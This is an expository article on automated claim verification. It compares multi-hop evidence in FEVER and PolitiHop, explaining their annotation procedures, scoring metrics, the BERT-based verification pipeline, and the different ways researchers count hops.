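# Multi-hop evidence in automated claim verification, compared with FEVER and other mostly single-sentence benchmarks

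## How claim verification works and how FEVER tests it

In automated claim verification, a program receives a factual claim, searches a large body of text such as Wikipedia for evidence, and judges whether that evidence supports or refutes the claim. Much of the research uses FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a benchmark, or fixed set of test cases with known answers. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues presented it in *FEVER* (2018).

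Some claims need only one sentence of evidence, while others require the program to combine two or more, sometimes from different pages. FEVER contains both kinds, but its creators report that only about one claim in six needs several sentences. The way they collected the claims largely explains this imbalance.

### From a claim to a verdict

One of FEVER's claims is that Justin Bieber's fourth album came out in 2017. *fever gold evidence*, a public copy of the benchmark that prints the evidence beside each claim, pairs this one with a single sentence from the singer's Wikipedia page: "His fourth studio album Purpose was released in November 2015". That sentence is enough to show that the claim is false.

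A program usually reaches a verdict in three stages, which *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) lists as document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification. Document retrieval searches all of Wikipedia for pages that might be relevant to the claim, in this case Bieber's page. Sentence retrieval, also called sentence selection, ranks the sentences on those pages and keeps a handful. Claim verification compares the claim with those sentences and outputs a verdict.

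The benchmark came with a simple system of this type. It ranked pages, and then sentences, by word overlap, giving rare words more weight, and kept the top five of each. Thorne and colleagues found that, among claims that need evidence, the five pages contained everything necessary for 55.30%, and the five sentences did for 44.22%. The verdict component, which runs last, cannot make up for sentences the earlier stages miss. It classified 80.82% of claims correctly when the researchers supplied the right sentences by hand, but only 52.09% when it used the sentences the earlier stages had found.

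The three stages became the standard design almost immediately. Most of the 23 teams in a summer 2018 competition kept this structure but replaced the components, as Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*.

A system sometimes retrieves all the evidence it needs and still gives the wrong verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, give an example from FEVER, the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Their system found the sentence that refutes it. The language model that produced the verdict generated reasoning that refuted the claim, but then output "supported" as the verdict. An automatic check found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

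The same error occurred with other claims. The team ran 293 claims from FEVER and two related benchmarks against stores of text so small that almost any search would reach the evidence. The system wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and for 33 of those the model's input contained the complete evidence. Finding the evidence was still hard in realistic conditions, though. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the system searched the full source collections instead of the small stores.

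### How FEVER's makers wrote and labelled the claims

FEVER contains 185,445 claims, all written by people. The researchers showed each annotator a random sentence from the introductory sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and asked them to write claims containing "a single piece of information" about the page's subject. The guidelines define a claim as one sentence about a single aspect of one entity.

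The researchers gave annotators a "dictionary" of the terms linked in the source sentence, with the opening sentence of each linked page. This was a compromise between limiting annotators to the source sentence, which would mostly have produced paraphrases that were trivial to check, and letting them draw freely on their general knowledge, which might have produced claims that were impossible to check in Wikipedia. For example, a sentence listing India's neighbours came with an entry describing China as the world's most populous country, so an annotator could write that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

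The annotators then altered their own claims in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate these mutations with the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK.

| Mutation | Altered claim |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
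| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

Some mutations preserve the truth of a claim and others destroy it or leave it open, so every claim went through a separate round of labelling. The annotators in this round knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They chose one of three labels:

- SUPPORTED, if sentences in Wikipedia give strong reason to believe the claim.
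- REFUTED, if sentences in Wikipedia give strong reason to believe it is false.
- NOT ENOUGH INFO, if no amount of information in Wikipedia would settle it.

For the first two labels, the annotators also recorded the sentences that justified their choice. Researchers later compare a program's findings with these sentences, called the gold evidence. A group of sentences that together suffice is an evidence set, and one claim can have several alternative sets. In one extreme case, the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert annotator added 34 sentences of evidence, most of them film credits.

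Annotators had to set aside their own knowledge, so some labels look odd. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. The guidelines recommend labeling that claim NOT ENOUGH INFO.

Five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims to test how reliable the labels were. Their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. To test the evidence, experts with no time limit searched Wikipedia for every usable sentence on a sample of claims. The ordinary annotators, whose guideline was two to three minutes per claim, had found 72.36% of the evidence the experts found, and 95.42% of what they marked was correct. A sentence missing from the gold evidence may therefore still be valid evidence.

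The instruction to state one fact matters most for the comparison with other benchmarks. An annotator who writes a one-fact claim from a single sentence will tend to write a claim that the sentence alone can settle. Most mutations do not change that. If an annotator changes a release date from 2015 to 2017, the original sentence now refutes the claim and is still sufficient evidence. A claim that combined two facts, such as an album's date and its producer's birthplace, might well have needed two sentences, but the guidelines discouraged such claims.

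The labelling round also favoured single-sentence evidence. Annotators needed no further evidence when one sentence settled a claim, and were otherwise told to add the minimal amount of supporting information. The dictionary had the opposite effect, because a claim built from a linked page often needs a sentence from that page as well, and it is probably the source of many of FEVER's harder claims. Thorne and colleagues did not compare their instruction with a looser one, so its effect is inferred from the guidelines rather than measured, though the inference is fairly safe.

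### Label accuracy and the FEVER score

Researchers report two metrics on FEVER. Label accuracy is the share of claims that receive the correct verdict, regardless of the evidence the program found. The FEVER score is the share of claims for which the program gives the correct verdict and, if the label requires evidence, finds at least one complete evidence set.

Suppose there are *n* claims. For claim *i*, let *a* equal 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 otherwise. Let *e* equal 1 if the claim's true label is NOT ENOUGH INFO, or if every sentence of at least one gold evidence set appears among the sentences the program submitted, and 0 otherwise. Then

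$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad \text{FEVER score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, e_i .$$

Only the first five sentences a system submits count. The official scoring program, sheffieldnlp's *FEVER Scorer*, drops any others without penalty, according to its documentation. It doesn't penalize irrelevant sentences among the five either, so there is no reason to submit fewer than five.

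A claim with a two-sentence evidence set shows the difference between the scores. FEVER includes the false claim that Ulysses S. Grant worked with George Washington. The gold evidence is the opening sentence of Grant's page, which says he was born in April 1822, and the opening sentence of Washington's, which says he died in 1799. Neither date alone refutes the claim. Suppose a program answers REFUTED and submits the sentence about Grant with four others, none of them the one about Washington. The verdict is right, so *a* = 1, but the evidence set is incomplete, so *e* = 0. The claim adds nothing to the FEVER score because partial evidence earns no credit.

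If the program answers a second claim of this kind correctly and this time submits both sentences, its label accuracy over the two claims is 100% and its FEVER score is 50%. On FEVER's test claims, the original system had a label accuracy of 50.91% and a FEVER score of 31.87%. UNC-NLP, which won the 2018 competition, narrowed the gap to four points, with a label accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%.

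A program that answers NOT ENOUGH INFO to every claim scores one third on both label accuracy and the FEVER score without retrieving any evidence, because the test set contains equal numbers of the three labels and NOT ENOUGH INFO claims need no evidence. Systems can also lose points for valid evidence that is missing from the gold annotations. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 test claims that their system had failed on label or evidence, and found that in 21.85% of them it had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed.

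More importantly for claims that need several sentences, the score measures whether the right sentences were among those submitted, but not whether the verdict depended on them. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, separated the effect of evidence on the score from its effect on verdicts. They used FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that adds tables and has a similar combined score. When they replaced the evidence from one retrieval system with evidence from a better one, the combined score rose by 9.61 points, while the share of correct verdicts rose by only 1.96. When they kept every old verdict and changed only the sentences and table cells submitted for scoring, the score still rose by 7.92 points. A program's score on such a measure can therefore rise substantially with almost no change in how well it judges claims.

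### Inference, BERT and attention

The verdict stage is a version of an older task, natural language inference, in which a program decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In an example from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), the premise describes a soccer game with several male players, and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" follows from it. In claim verification, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Entailment, contradiction and neutral correspond roughly to SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO.

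From about 2019, most systems handled this step with BERT, a neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). They trained it on a large amount of unlabelled text, mainly by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the network predict them. Other researchers can then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples of their own task. For claim verification, the input is a single sequence containing a special marker, the claim and an evidence sentence, in that order. BERT turns the marker and each word piece into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version. Fine-tuning trains the marker's final vector, called the CLS vector (for "classification"), to summarise the whole input. One further layer converts this vector into three numbers, one for each label, and the softmax function turns those into probabilities.

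Inside BERT, information moves between words by attention, the operation at the centre of the Transformer design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). From each position's vector the network computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what a position is looking for, the key for what a position can be matched on, and the value for the content it passes along. To update one position with query *q*, the network compares *q* with the key *k* of every position, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values *v* in those proportions:

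$$\text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})} .$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the comparison scores from growing too large. Softmax then converts the scaled scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is mostly the first position's value, with some of the second's. Training adjusts how the network computes queries, keys and values, and so determines which positions draw on which. When all the positions belong to the same sequence, the operation is called self-attention.

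Self-attention relates only words in the same input sequence. If a system runs BERT once on the Grant claim with the sentence about Grant, and again with the sentence about Washington, it gets two summary vectors, one based on the birth date and the other on the death date, but it has not yet compared the dates. The teams in the 2018 competition, working before BERT came out, also had to choose whether to process evidence sentences together or separately. UNC-NLP joined all the selected sentences into one text before the verdict. Columbia NLP took a majority vote over the sentences, a method poorly suited to claims that no single sentence can settle.

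Work on such claims borrows data and methods from question answering, particularly from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). This dataset contains about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each question comes with its answer and the sentences that the question's writer used to reach it.

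## What a hop is, and when several sentences form a chain

To refute the claim that Ulysses S. Grant worked with George Washington, a program has to use two sentences, one with Grant's date of birth and one with Washington's date of death. Researchers often call such claims multi-hop, a hop being roughly a step from one piece of evidence to another. But they use the term for several situations and count hops differently. A claim that needs two sentences may or may not need them in a particular order, and some claims annotated with two sentences need only one.

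### Minimal sufficient evidence

A set of sentences is sufficient if it settles the claim, and minimal if no smaller part of it would. More exactly, let *J(S)* be the verdict that a set of sentences *S* justifies, with *J(S)* = NEI (not enough info) when *S* leaves the claim open. An evidence set *E* is a minimal sufficient set if

$$J(E) \neq \text{NEI} \quad \text{and} \quad J(E') = \text{NEI} \ \text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E .$$

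Removing one sentence at a time tests whether an evidence set is minimal. If the remaining sentences still settle the claim, the set is not minimal. Smaller subsets don't need testing as long as extra sentences never undo a verdict, because any subset that settles the claim would still settle it as part of a larger one.

Extra sentences sometimes change a verdict. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020) presented PolitiHop, a dataset of 500 claims that journalists at the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined. Each claim is labelled true, false or half-true. One sentence might justify "true" by confirming a politician's figure, but the verdict would change to "half-true" if another sentence showed that the figure comes from an unusual year. For claims like this, the test for a chain has to be whether any smaller set of sentences justifies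 the same verdict.

Sufficiency also depends on what prior knowledge the reader may use, and FEVER's annotators had to set aside their own. The guidelines by Thorne and colleagues include the example claim that Colin Firth is a Gemini. Firth's page gives his birthday as September 10, and according to the Gemini page, the sun passes through the sign between May 21 and June 21. Anyone who knows the zodiac can refute the claim from the birthday alone, so it needs two sentences only because the rules exclude that knowledge.

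The evidence sets in these datasets are not always minimal, or even sufficient. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 annotated FEVER claims themselves, most of the faulty ones had the right label but too little evidence. PolitiHop's evidence sets are more likely to contain too much. FEVER's annotators had to select the minimal amount of supporting information, whereas Ostrowski and colleagues wanted sentences that "sum up the whole article while providing as much evidence as possible". Annotators who follow that instruction will sometimes include sentences the verdict doesn't need, so a long evidence set in PolitiHop does not prove that the claim needed all of it.

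FEVER's evidence has superfluous sentences too. *GEAR* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses the false claim that *Giada at Home* was only available on DVD as an example of one that no single sentence can settle. The evidence is a sentence saying that it is a television show that first aired on the Food Network, and another saying that the Food Network is a television channel. But the first sentence seems to be enough, since a television show that has aired was not available only on DVD, and the second adds very little.

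### Alternatives, conjunctions and bridges

A claim can have "multiple evidence" in at least three senses. It may have alternative sets of evidence, each of which settles it. It may have separate parts, each with its own evidence sentence, so the evidence is a conjunction. Or a bridge entity (a person, place or thing that the claim does not name) may link the sentences.

The FEVER guidelines illustrate alternatives and conjunction with a single claim, that George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732. According to the guidelines, the opening sentence of Washington's page is enough. So is a pair of later sentences, one about his command of the Continental Army and one giving his birth date. The pair is a conjunction, and it is also an alternative to the opening sentence. (As the guidelines print it, the opening sentence doesn't actually contain the birth year. On the printed text, it could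 only replace the sentence about the army.)

To support a conjunction, "*A* and *B*", a program needs evidence for both parts, but it can refute the claim with evidence against either one. If the claim had said that Washington was a soldier born in 1742, the sentence with his birth date would have been enough to refute it.

The claim "Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist" is a conjunction whose evidence is on a single page. One sentence describes Jardine as "an American musician, singer and songwriter who co-founded the Beach Boys", and the next says he is best known as the band's rhythm guitarist. The first sentence alone doesn't show what he plays, and the second alone doesn't show that he is American. Since either one by itself supports only part of the claim, the justified verdict would be NOT ENOUGH INFO.

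This assumes that the reader knows who "he" is in the guitarist sentence. FEVER's annotators could use the page title to work that out, though the dataset does not record when they did. *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by giving its model the page title along with each sentence. "The band" also refers back to the earlier sentence, but the claim doesn't mention a band, so the verdict does not depend on which band it was.

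A program can find the two sentences about Jardine in either order. Zhou and colleagues' system ranked the guitarist sentence first, while Liu and colleagues, who borrow the example, list the musician sentence first. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the pair a "reasoning chain", which uses the word "chain" loosely, since each sentence is plainly relevant to the claim even without the other.

The claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the ..." contains a bridge. Thorne and colleagues pair it with a sentence from the page on the riots, which places them in Los Angeles County, and one from the page on the county, which says that it is the country's most populous. Los Angeles County is the bridge entity. Removing either sentence leaves NOT ENOUGH INFO, because the reader no longer knows either where the riots happened or how that county ranks. Unlike a conjunction,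 a bridge usually needs both sentences even when the claim is false. If the claim had put the riots in the *least* populous county, a program would still have needed both to refute it.

The claim does not name Los Angeles County, but it describes it in almost the same words as the sentence on the county's page. A search for "most populous county in the USA" could well find that sentence first. People usually imagine a search for such evidence going from the riots to the county and then to the county's population. A bridge can force that order, but this one does not quite do so.

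Another claim in the FEVER guidelines, that John McCain is a conservative, is much harder to verify without finding the evidence in a particular order. One sentence identifies McCain as the Republican nominee in 2008, and another gives the Republican Party's current ideology as American conservatism. (The guidelines print the pair under "Refuted by", evidently by mistake.) Nothing in the claim points to the Republican Party, so someone who didn't know McCain's party would have no reason to choose the sentence about its ideology over the thousands of others on Wikipedia that mention conservatism. This evidence forms a chain in a stricter sense, because only someone who knows the fact in the first sentence can see that the second is relevant.

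Evidence from two pages need not involve a bridge. The Grant claim names both Grant and Washington, and the Firth claim names both Firth and Gemini, so a program can look up either page first. This makes the evidence as easy to search for as the evidence for a conjunction. The claims are not quite conjunctions, though, because the program that gives the verdict must compare dates from the two pages, such as Grant's birth date and Washington's death date, instead of checking two parts of the claim separately.

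The annotation process reflects the same difference. When an annotator highlighted a sentence, FEVER's annotation tool automatically offered sentences from the pages linked in it, which suits a bridge like the Republican Party. For Firth, the annotator following the guidelines looks up the page on Gemini and adds it by hand, because the claim mentions Gemini but Firth's page does not supply it.

### A claim with two alternative sets

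In one PolitiFact article included in PolitiHop, Ostrowski and colleagues mark two alternative evidence sets that rest on quite different arguments against the claim. The claim, made in the title of a February 2020 YouTube video, was that 20 million Chinese people had converted to Islam after proof that the coronavirus did not affect Muslims. PolitiFact describes the footage as a room full of men reciting what sounds like the Muslim statement of faith.

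One argument uses dates to show that the footage is older than the virus. The footage was on Facebook by 26 May 2019 and on YouTube by 7 November 2019, both before the first report of the outbreak on 31 December 2019. A reader who cannot use outside knowledge needs the sentence with the outbreak date, but not the one about the Facebook post, because the YouTube post is also earlier than the outbreak. The three sentences together are therefore sufficient for this argument but not minimal. The YouTube sentence also quotes a title that places the conversions in the Philippines and puts their number in the hundreds.

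The other argument is that Muslims are not immune. One sentence says so outright, which is enough to refute the claim, since nobody can have proved a false statement. The sentences after it give supporting details that would make a much weaker case on their own. One reports that Iran had become the second focal point of the epidemic, which counts against immunity only if the reader knows that most Iranians are Muslims. Others mention pilgrims who "might carry the virus" and a risk to inmates in China's Muslim prison camps, but they don't say that Muslims had caught it.

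The verdict "false" remains justified if any single sentence is removed from the article, because the other argument still supports it. Alternatives differ in this way from conjunctions and bridges, where removing one sentence is enough to leave the verdict unjustified.

The argument from the dates is the weaker of the two, because the dates show only that the video cannot be a record of what its title describes. Twenty million people could still have converted. A fact-checker can reasonably call a claim false when its only evidence turns out to be bogus, but under FEVER's rules an annotator with nothing but the dates might have had to choose NOT ENOUGH INFO. So whether a set of evidence is sufficient can depend on the dataset.

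When a claim has alternative evidence sets, a system needs to find only one complete set on PolitiHop's test claims, as on FEVER. For training, Ostrowski and colleagues made each alternative set a separate example, turning 300 claims into 733 examples. A claim with two sets therefore appears twice, each time with only one set marked as evidence. When the input is the whole article, the model is presumably penalized in each copy for selecting valid evidence from the other set.

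### Three ways to count hops

Ostrowski and colleagues mostly count hops by sentence. They describe FEVER, where most evidence is one or two sentences long, as having "short chains of one or two hops". A single sentence therefore counts as one hop, which makes sense if the first hop runs from the claim to the evidence. Counting only the steps between sentences would give one hop fewer each time.

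Others count hops by document. Thorne and colleagues use "multi-hop inference" for claims whose evidence comes from more than one Wikipedia page. HoVer, a later benchmark, also counts documents and sorts its claims by the shape of the reasoning graph that connects those documents.

A hop can also mean a layer of a neural network. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer-XH*, extended the Transformer with extra hop attention, an operation that passes information between separate pieces of text. Ostrowski and colleagues, who tested this model on PolitiHop, count each layer that performs the operation as one hop, so three layers correspond to "three-hop reasoning". The researchers choose the number of layers before the model processes any claim. In their version, every sentence connects directly to every other, so information can travel between any two sentences in a single layer.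 Further layers add rounds of exchange, whether or not the claim needs them.

The three counts can disagree about the same claim:

| Claim | Sentences | Documents | Layers in a three-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justin Bieber's fourth album came out in 2017 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA | 2 | 2 | 3 |
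| 20 million Chinese people converted to Islam (argument about dates) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The Jardine claim is thus two-hop by sentence and one-hop by document. PolitiHop contains no multi-hop claims if hops are counted by document, because the annotators took all the evidence for each claim from a single PolitiFact article.

This is because journalists have already gathered the evidence, not because political claims are easy to research. The article on the converts, for example, combines material from Facebook, YouTube, *The New York Times* and *Newsweek* in a single text. Ostrowski and colleagues wanted to measure how often the original sources could supply the evidence instead. Their annotators followed the links and looked for equivalent passages, but did not collect enough data for a reliable answer.

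### What "in sequence" can mean

Saying that a multi-hop claim needs its evidence "in sequence" is ambiguous. It could mean the order in which someone has to find the sentences, the order in which an argument uses them, or their order on the page.

The order in which a program finds sentences matters when it needs information from one to search for the next, as with McCain and the Republican Party. Conjunctions, alternatives and some bridges don't require a particular order.

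The order of the premises does not affect whether they support a conclusion. An argument from two sentences may need only one step, which uses both at once. Longer arguments can have intermediate conclusions, which do have an order. In the argument about dates, the reader first works out that the footage is older than the outbreak, and only then that it cannot show conversions caused by the outbreak. But the reader can still learn the two dates in either order.

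Writers choose the order of their sentences, which can differ from the order of the inference. Journalists often put the conclusion before the premises. PolitiFact, for example, states that Muslims are not immune and then gives the reports from Iran and elsewhere as grounds.

PolitiHop's annotators had to pick chains "where each sentence follows from the previous one". In the article on the converts, this can be true only in a loose sense. The YouTube post is a second example of what the Facebook post shows, and the sentence about Iran gives a reason for the one before it. Neither is a logical consequence of the previous sentence, so "follows" seems to mean something closer to "reads on naturally from".

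A system doesn't have to reproduce any order the annotators had in mind. The data files that Ostrowski and colleagues published store each chain as a list of sentence numbers, but the task is only to label each sentence in the article 1 if it is evidence and 0 if it isn't. These labels identify a set of sentences but not their order. In practice, the models rank sentences by importance and keep the top six, and the metrics check which sentences are among them, so a three-sentence chain earns the same score in any order. Ostrowski and colleagues also tried giving the models each sentence's position in the article, but this position doesn't show where the sentence belongs in the argument.

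FEVER discards order even more explicitly. Under its guidelines, selecting sentence 2 and then sentence 3 is the same as selecting 3 and then 2, because the researchers sort the sentences into document order anyway. An annotator who went from McCain's page to the Republican Party's found the evidence in a particular order, but the evidence set does not preserve it. A FEVER system still has to repeat the search, since it starts with only the claim and Wikipedia, whereas a PolitiHop system receives the whole article at once and never has to find one sentence in order to look for another.

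## How many sentences a claim needs: FEVER, PolitiHop and later datasets

Ostrowski and colleagues report that 83.2% of FEVER's claims require only one sentence of evidence, compared with 24.8% of PolitiHop's. They take this as a sign that PolitiHop is the more complex task. But the two datasets' annotators followed different instructions and read different kinds of text, so part of the gap may come from how they collected the evidence rather than from the claims themselves.

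### Three figures for FEVER

Thorne and colleagues give three figures for the amount of evidence behind FEVER's claims, and they are easy to mix up.

| Share of claims | What it measures | Remaining claims |
|---|---|---|
| 31.75% | Annotators judged more than one sentence to be appropriate evidence | 68.25% |
| 16.82% | The verdict requires a combination of several sentences | 83.18% |
| 12.15% | The combined sentences come from more than one page | 87.85% |

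The 31.75% of claims with several appropriate evidence sentences includes the 16.82% that require more than one, since a claim that requires several sentences must also have several appropriate ones. The remaining 14.93% have several usable sentences but need only one. For example, any one of Akshay Kumar's film credits would support "Akshay Kumar is an actor". Reading 31.75% as the share of multi-hop claims would therefore nearly double the real figure.

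About 72% of the claims that need several sentences need sentences from more than one page (12.15% of all claims, out of 16.82%). The rest, 4.67% of all claims, need several sentences from a single page, as the claim about Al Jardine does.

Ostrowski and colleagues do not explain their 83.2% figure, but it appears to be 100% minus 16.82%. *CFEVER* (2024), which presents a Chinese dataset modelled on FEVER, credits HoVer with the finding that 87% of FEVER's claims require only one Wikipedia page. *EX-FEVER* (2023), which presents another multi-hop dataset, puts the share at "over 87%". This figure also seems to come from subtraction, since 100% minus 12.15% is 87.85%. So the 83.2% and 87% figures are probably not new measurements of FEVER, and they don't conflict, because the first concerns sentences and the second concerns pages.

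Thorne and colleagues do not say whether their total includes claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. These claims have no evidence set, so if the total includes them, the subtraction wrongly counts them as requiring one sentence.

Liu and colleagues sorted the claims in FEVER's development set by their gold evidence, leaving out those labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. Of the remaining 13,332 claims, 11,372 need one piece of evidence and 1,960 (14.7%) need more. Those 1,960 claims make up 9.8% of the full development set of 19,998.

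In FEVER as a whole, 48,971 of the 185,445 claims are labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. If 16.82% is a share of all claims, about 22.9% of those with a definite verdict need several sentences, well above the 14.7% that Liu and colleagues found. If it is a share of the claims with a definite verdict, the two figures differ by about two percentage points. So Thorne and colleagues probably left out the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims too, unless the development set is unusual. In either case, one sentence is enough for about 77% to 85% of the claims that need evidence.

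### PolitiHop and LIAR-PLUS

The PolitiFact articles from which PolitiHop's annotators chose their evidence average about 570 words.

| | Training claims | Test claims |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 300 | 200 |
| Annotators per claim | 1 | 2 |
| Sentences per article | 28 | 28 |
| Evidence sets per article | 2.44 | 4.08 |
| Sentences per evidence set | 2.59 | 2.88 |
| False, half-true, true | 216, 47, 37 | 149, 30, 21 |

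The test articles have many more marked sets of alternative evidence than the training articles, mostly because two people annotated each test article and the researchers pooled their choices. At the training rate, two annotators would have marked 4.88 sets per article between them, before merging duplicates. The number of alternatives found therefore depends partly on how many people look for them.

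Ostrowski and colleagues also report 11.75 evidence sentences per test article, but they probably counted a sentence once for every set it belongs to, because 11.75 is exactly the number of sets multiplied by the number of sentences in each. If so, there are fewer different sentences, and they make up less than the roughly two-fifths of the text that 11.75 would imply.

It is also unclear whether 24.8% is a share of claims or of evidence sets. The wording suggests claims, and 124 of 500 claims would give that figure, but so would 182 of the 733 training examples, each of which is a separate evidence set. The difference matters because a claim with a one-sentence set and a three-sentence set needs only one sentence. If 24.8% of sets have one sentence, and the lengths of a claim's sets are unrelated to each other, then with 2.44 sets per claim, about half the claims would have at least one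 single-sentence set. Sets for the same claim probably resemble each other, so the real share would be lower than half, but it could still be well above 24.8%.

Five hundred claims are not many for training a neural network, and Ostrowski and colleagues also trained their models on a larger related dataset, LIAR-PLUS. By their account, it builds on LIAR, a set of 12,800 claims that William Yang Wang collected from PolitiFact in 2017. In 2018, Tariq Alhindi and colleagues added summaries extracted automatically from the PolitiFact articles.

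The summaries in LIAR-PLUS explain the verdict in general terms but leave out details of the evidence. Nobody marked which sentences in an article lead to the verdict or separated one line of argument from another, so every claim has just one evidence set. The dataset gives a model many more examples of political claims and verdicts, but it cannot be used to measure how many sentences a claim needs.

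### Is PolitiHop harder?

Chance cannot explain the 58-point gap between FEVER's 83.2% and PolitiHop's 24.8%. If PolitiHop's 500 claims were a random sample, its figure would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points, and FEVER's would have a margin of about 0.2.

The instructions to annotators are a more serious problem. FEVER's annotators were told to keep evidence to a minimum, selecting only the first of several equally relevant entries, such as films in a list, while PolitiHop's were told to include as much evidence as possible. If an annotator adds a sentence of context to one that already settles the claim, the claim appears to need more than one sentence. PolitiHop's annotation procedure did not include removing a sentence to check whether the others were still enough, so one sentence could probably settle more than 24.8% of its claims.

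But surplus evidence would have to be very common to close the gap. About 75 of every hundred PolitiHop claims seem to need several sentences. PolitiHop would match FEVER only if one sentence were enough for 58 of those 75, or nearly four in five.

Annotators often select surplus evidence even under stricter instructions. In *FEVEROUS*, Aly, Guo and colleagues compared the evidence that different annotators chose for the same claims. For 27% of the claims, one annotator's evidence was a proper subset of another's, which suggests that the larger selection sometimes contained more than the verdict required. PolitiHop's instructions probably produced a higher rate of surplus evidence, but four in five seems unlikely.

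Taking evidence from a journalist's article could bias the count in either direction. Journalists add examples, quotations and restatements to persuade readers, and annotators may select these as evidence. But the article also contains the journalist's own conclusions, and one conclusion can replace several pieces of evidence. The statement that Muslims are not immune to COVID-19 is enough to refute the claim about the converts, but a fact-checker working from medical and news reports might need several to establish it. In that respect, PolitiHop may understate how much evidence its claims need.

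Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) raise a related objection in *AVeriTeC*. They class the evidence in both PolitiHop and LIAR-PLUS as "leaked", meaning that it includes material from after the claim was made. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes an attempt to remove such material from the evidence for 3,000 random claims in a PolitiFact dataset. Researchers deleted by hand any analysis that appeared after the claim was published, leaving only facts that already existed. The paper gives the length of the remaining evidence in tokens (words or pieces of words), which does not show how many sentences a verdict needs.

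FEVER's ordinary annotators found only 72.36% of the evidence that experts found. Finding another evidence set can reduce the number of sentences a claim needs but cannot increase it, so adding the missing evidence would, if anything, raise FEVER's single-sentence share above 83.2%. The same reasoning applies to PolitiHop, especially to the 300 training claims that only one person annotated.

Some of FEVER's evidence sets contain too little evidence. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 claims and judged 91.2% correctly annotated, which leaves about 20 faulty ones. Four of those had the wrong label, so at most 16 had insufficient evidence. Even if all 16 seemed to need one sentence but really needed more, correcting for errors at that rate would lower FEVER's share of single-sentence claims only to around 75%. PolitiHop's share would match that only if one sentence were enough for two-thirds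 of the claims that appear to need several.

Ostrowski and colleagues also cite annotator agreement as evidence of PolitiHop's complexity. On verdicts, Fleiss's kappa was 0.684 for FEVER and 0.637 for PolitiHop. (Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.638 for PolitiHop.) Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the share of cases where annotators agreed, and *P*ₑ is the share expected if they had picked labels at random in the same overall proportions. When one label dominates, random picks often match, so *P*ₑ is high and the same observed agreement gives a lower kappa.

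About 75% of PolitiHop's test claims are false. If the annotators used the labels in roughly the proportions of the final data, the agreement expected by chance (*P*ₑ) is about 0.59 for PolitiHop and 0.38 for FEVER. The reported kappas then imply an observed agreement (*P*ₒ) of about 85% on PolitiHop and 80% on FEVER, so PolitiHop's annotators may have agreed more often despite the lower kappa. Sampling error could also explain the small difference between the kappas, since PolitiHop's is based on only 200 claims.

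The choice of statistic can matter more than this difference. Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured agreement on 100 AVeriTeC claims and got 0.619 with a version of kappa suited to unbalanced labels and 0.503 with Fleiss' kappa.

PolitiHop also started with a "not enough evidence" label, which annotators used rarely and disagreed about. Ostrowski and colleagues dropped it and gave those claims one of the other labels. FEVER kept its equivalent, so the two sets of annotators were choosing between different options.

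Annotators agreed much less on which sentences count as evidence. Agreement was 0.437 when averaged over PolitiHop's articles and 0.400 when the researchers pooled all the sentences, and it was higher for shorter articles. This low agreement makes any one evidence set an unreliable standard for judging a program. It affects the average length of the sets less, because two annotators can each choose three sentences without choosing the same three.

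Even a perfect count of sentences would not show which dataset is harder overall, because a PolitiHop system chooses from about 28 sentences that a journalist has already gathered, while a FEVER system searches 25.1 million. A long set of evidence is also not always hard to reason about. Checking the claim that Grant worked with Washington requires comparing two dates, whereas a longer set from a news article might make the same point three times.

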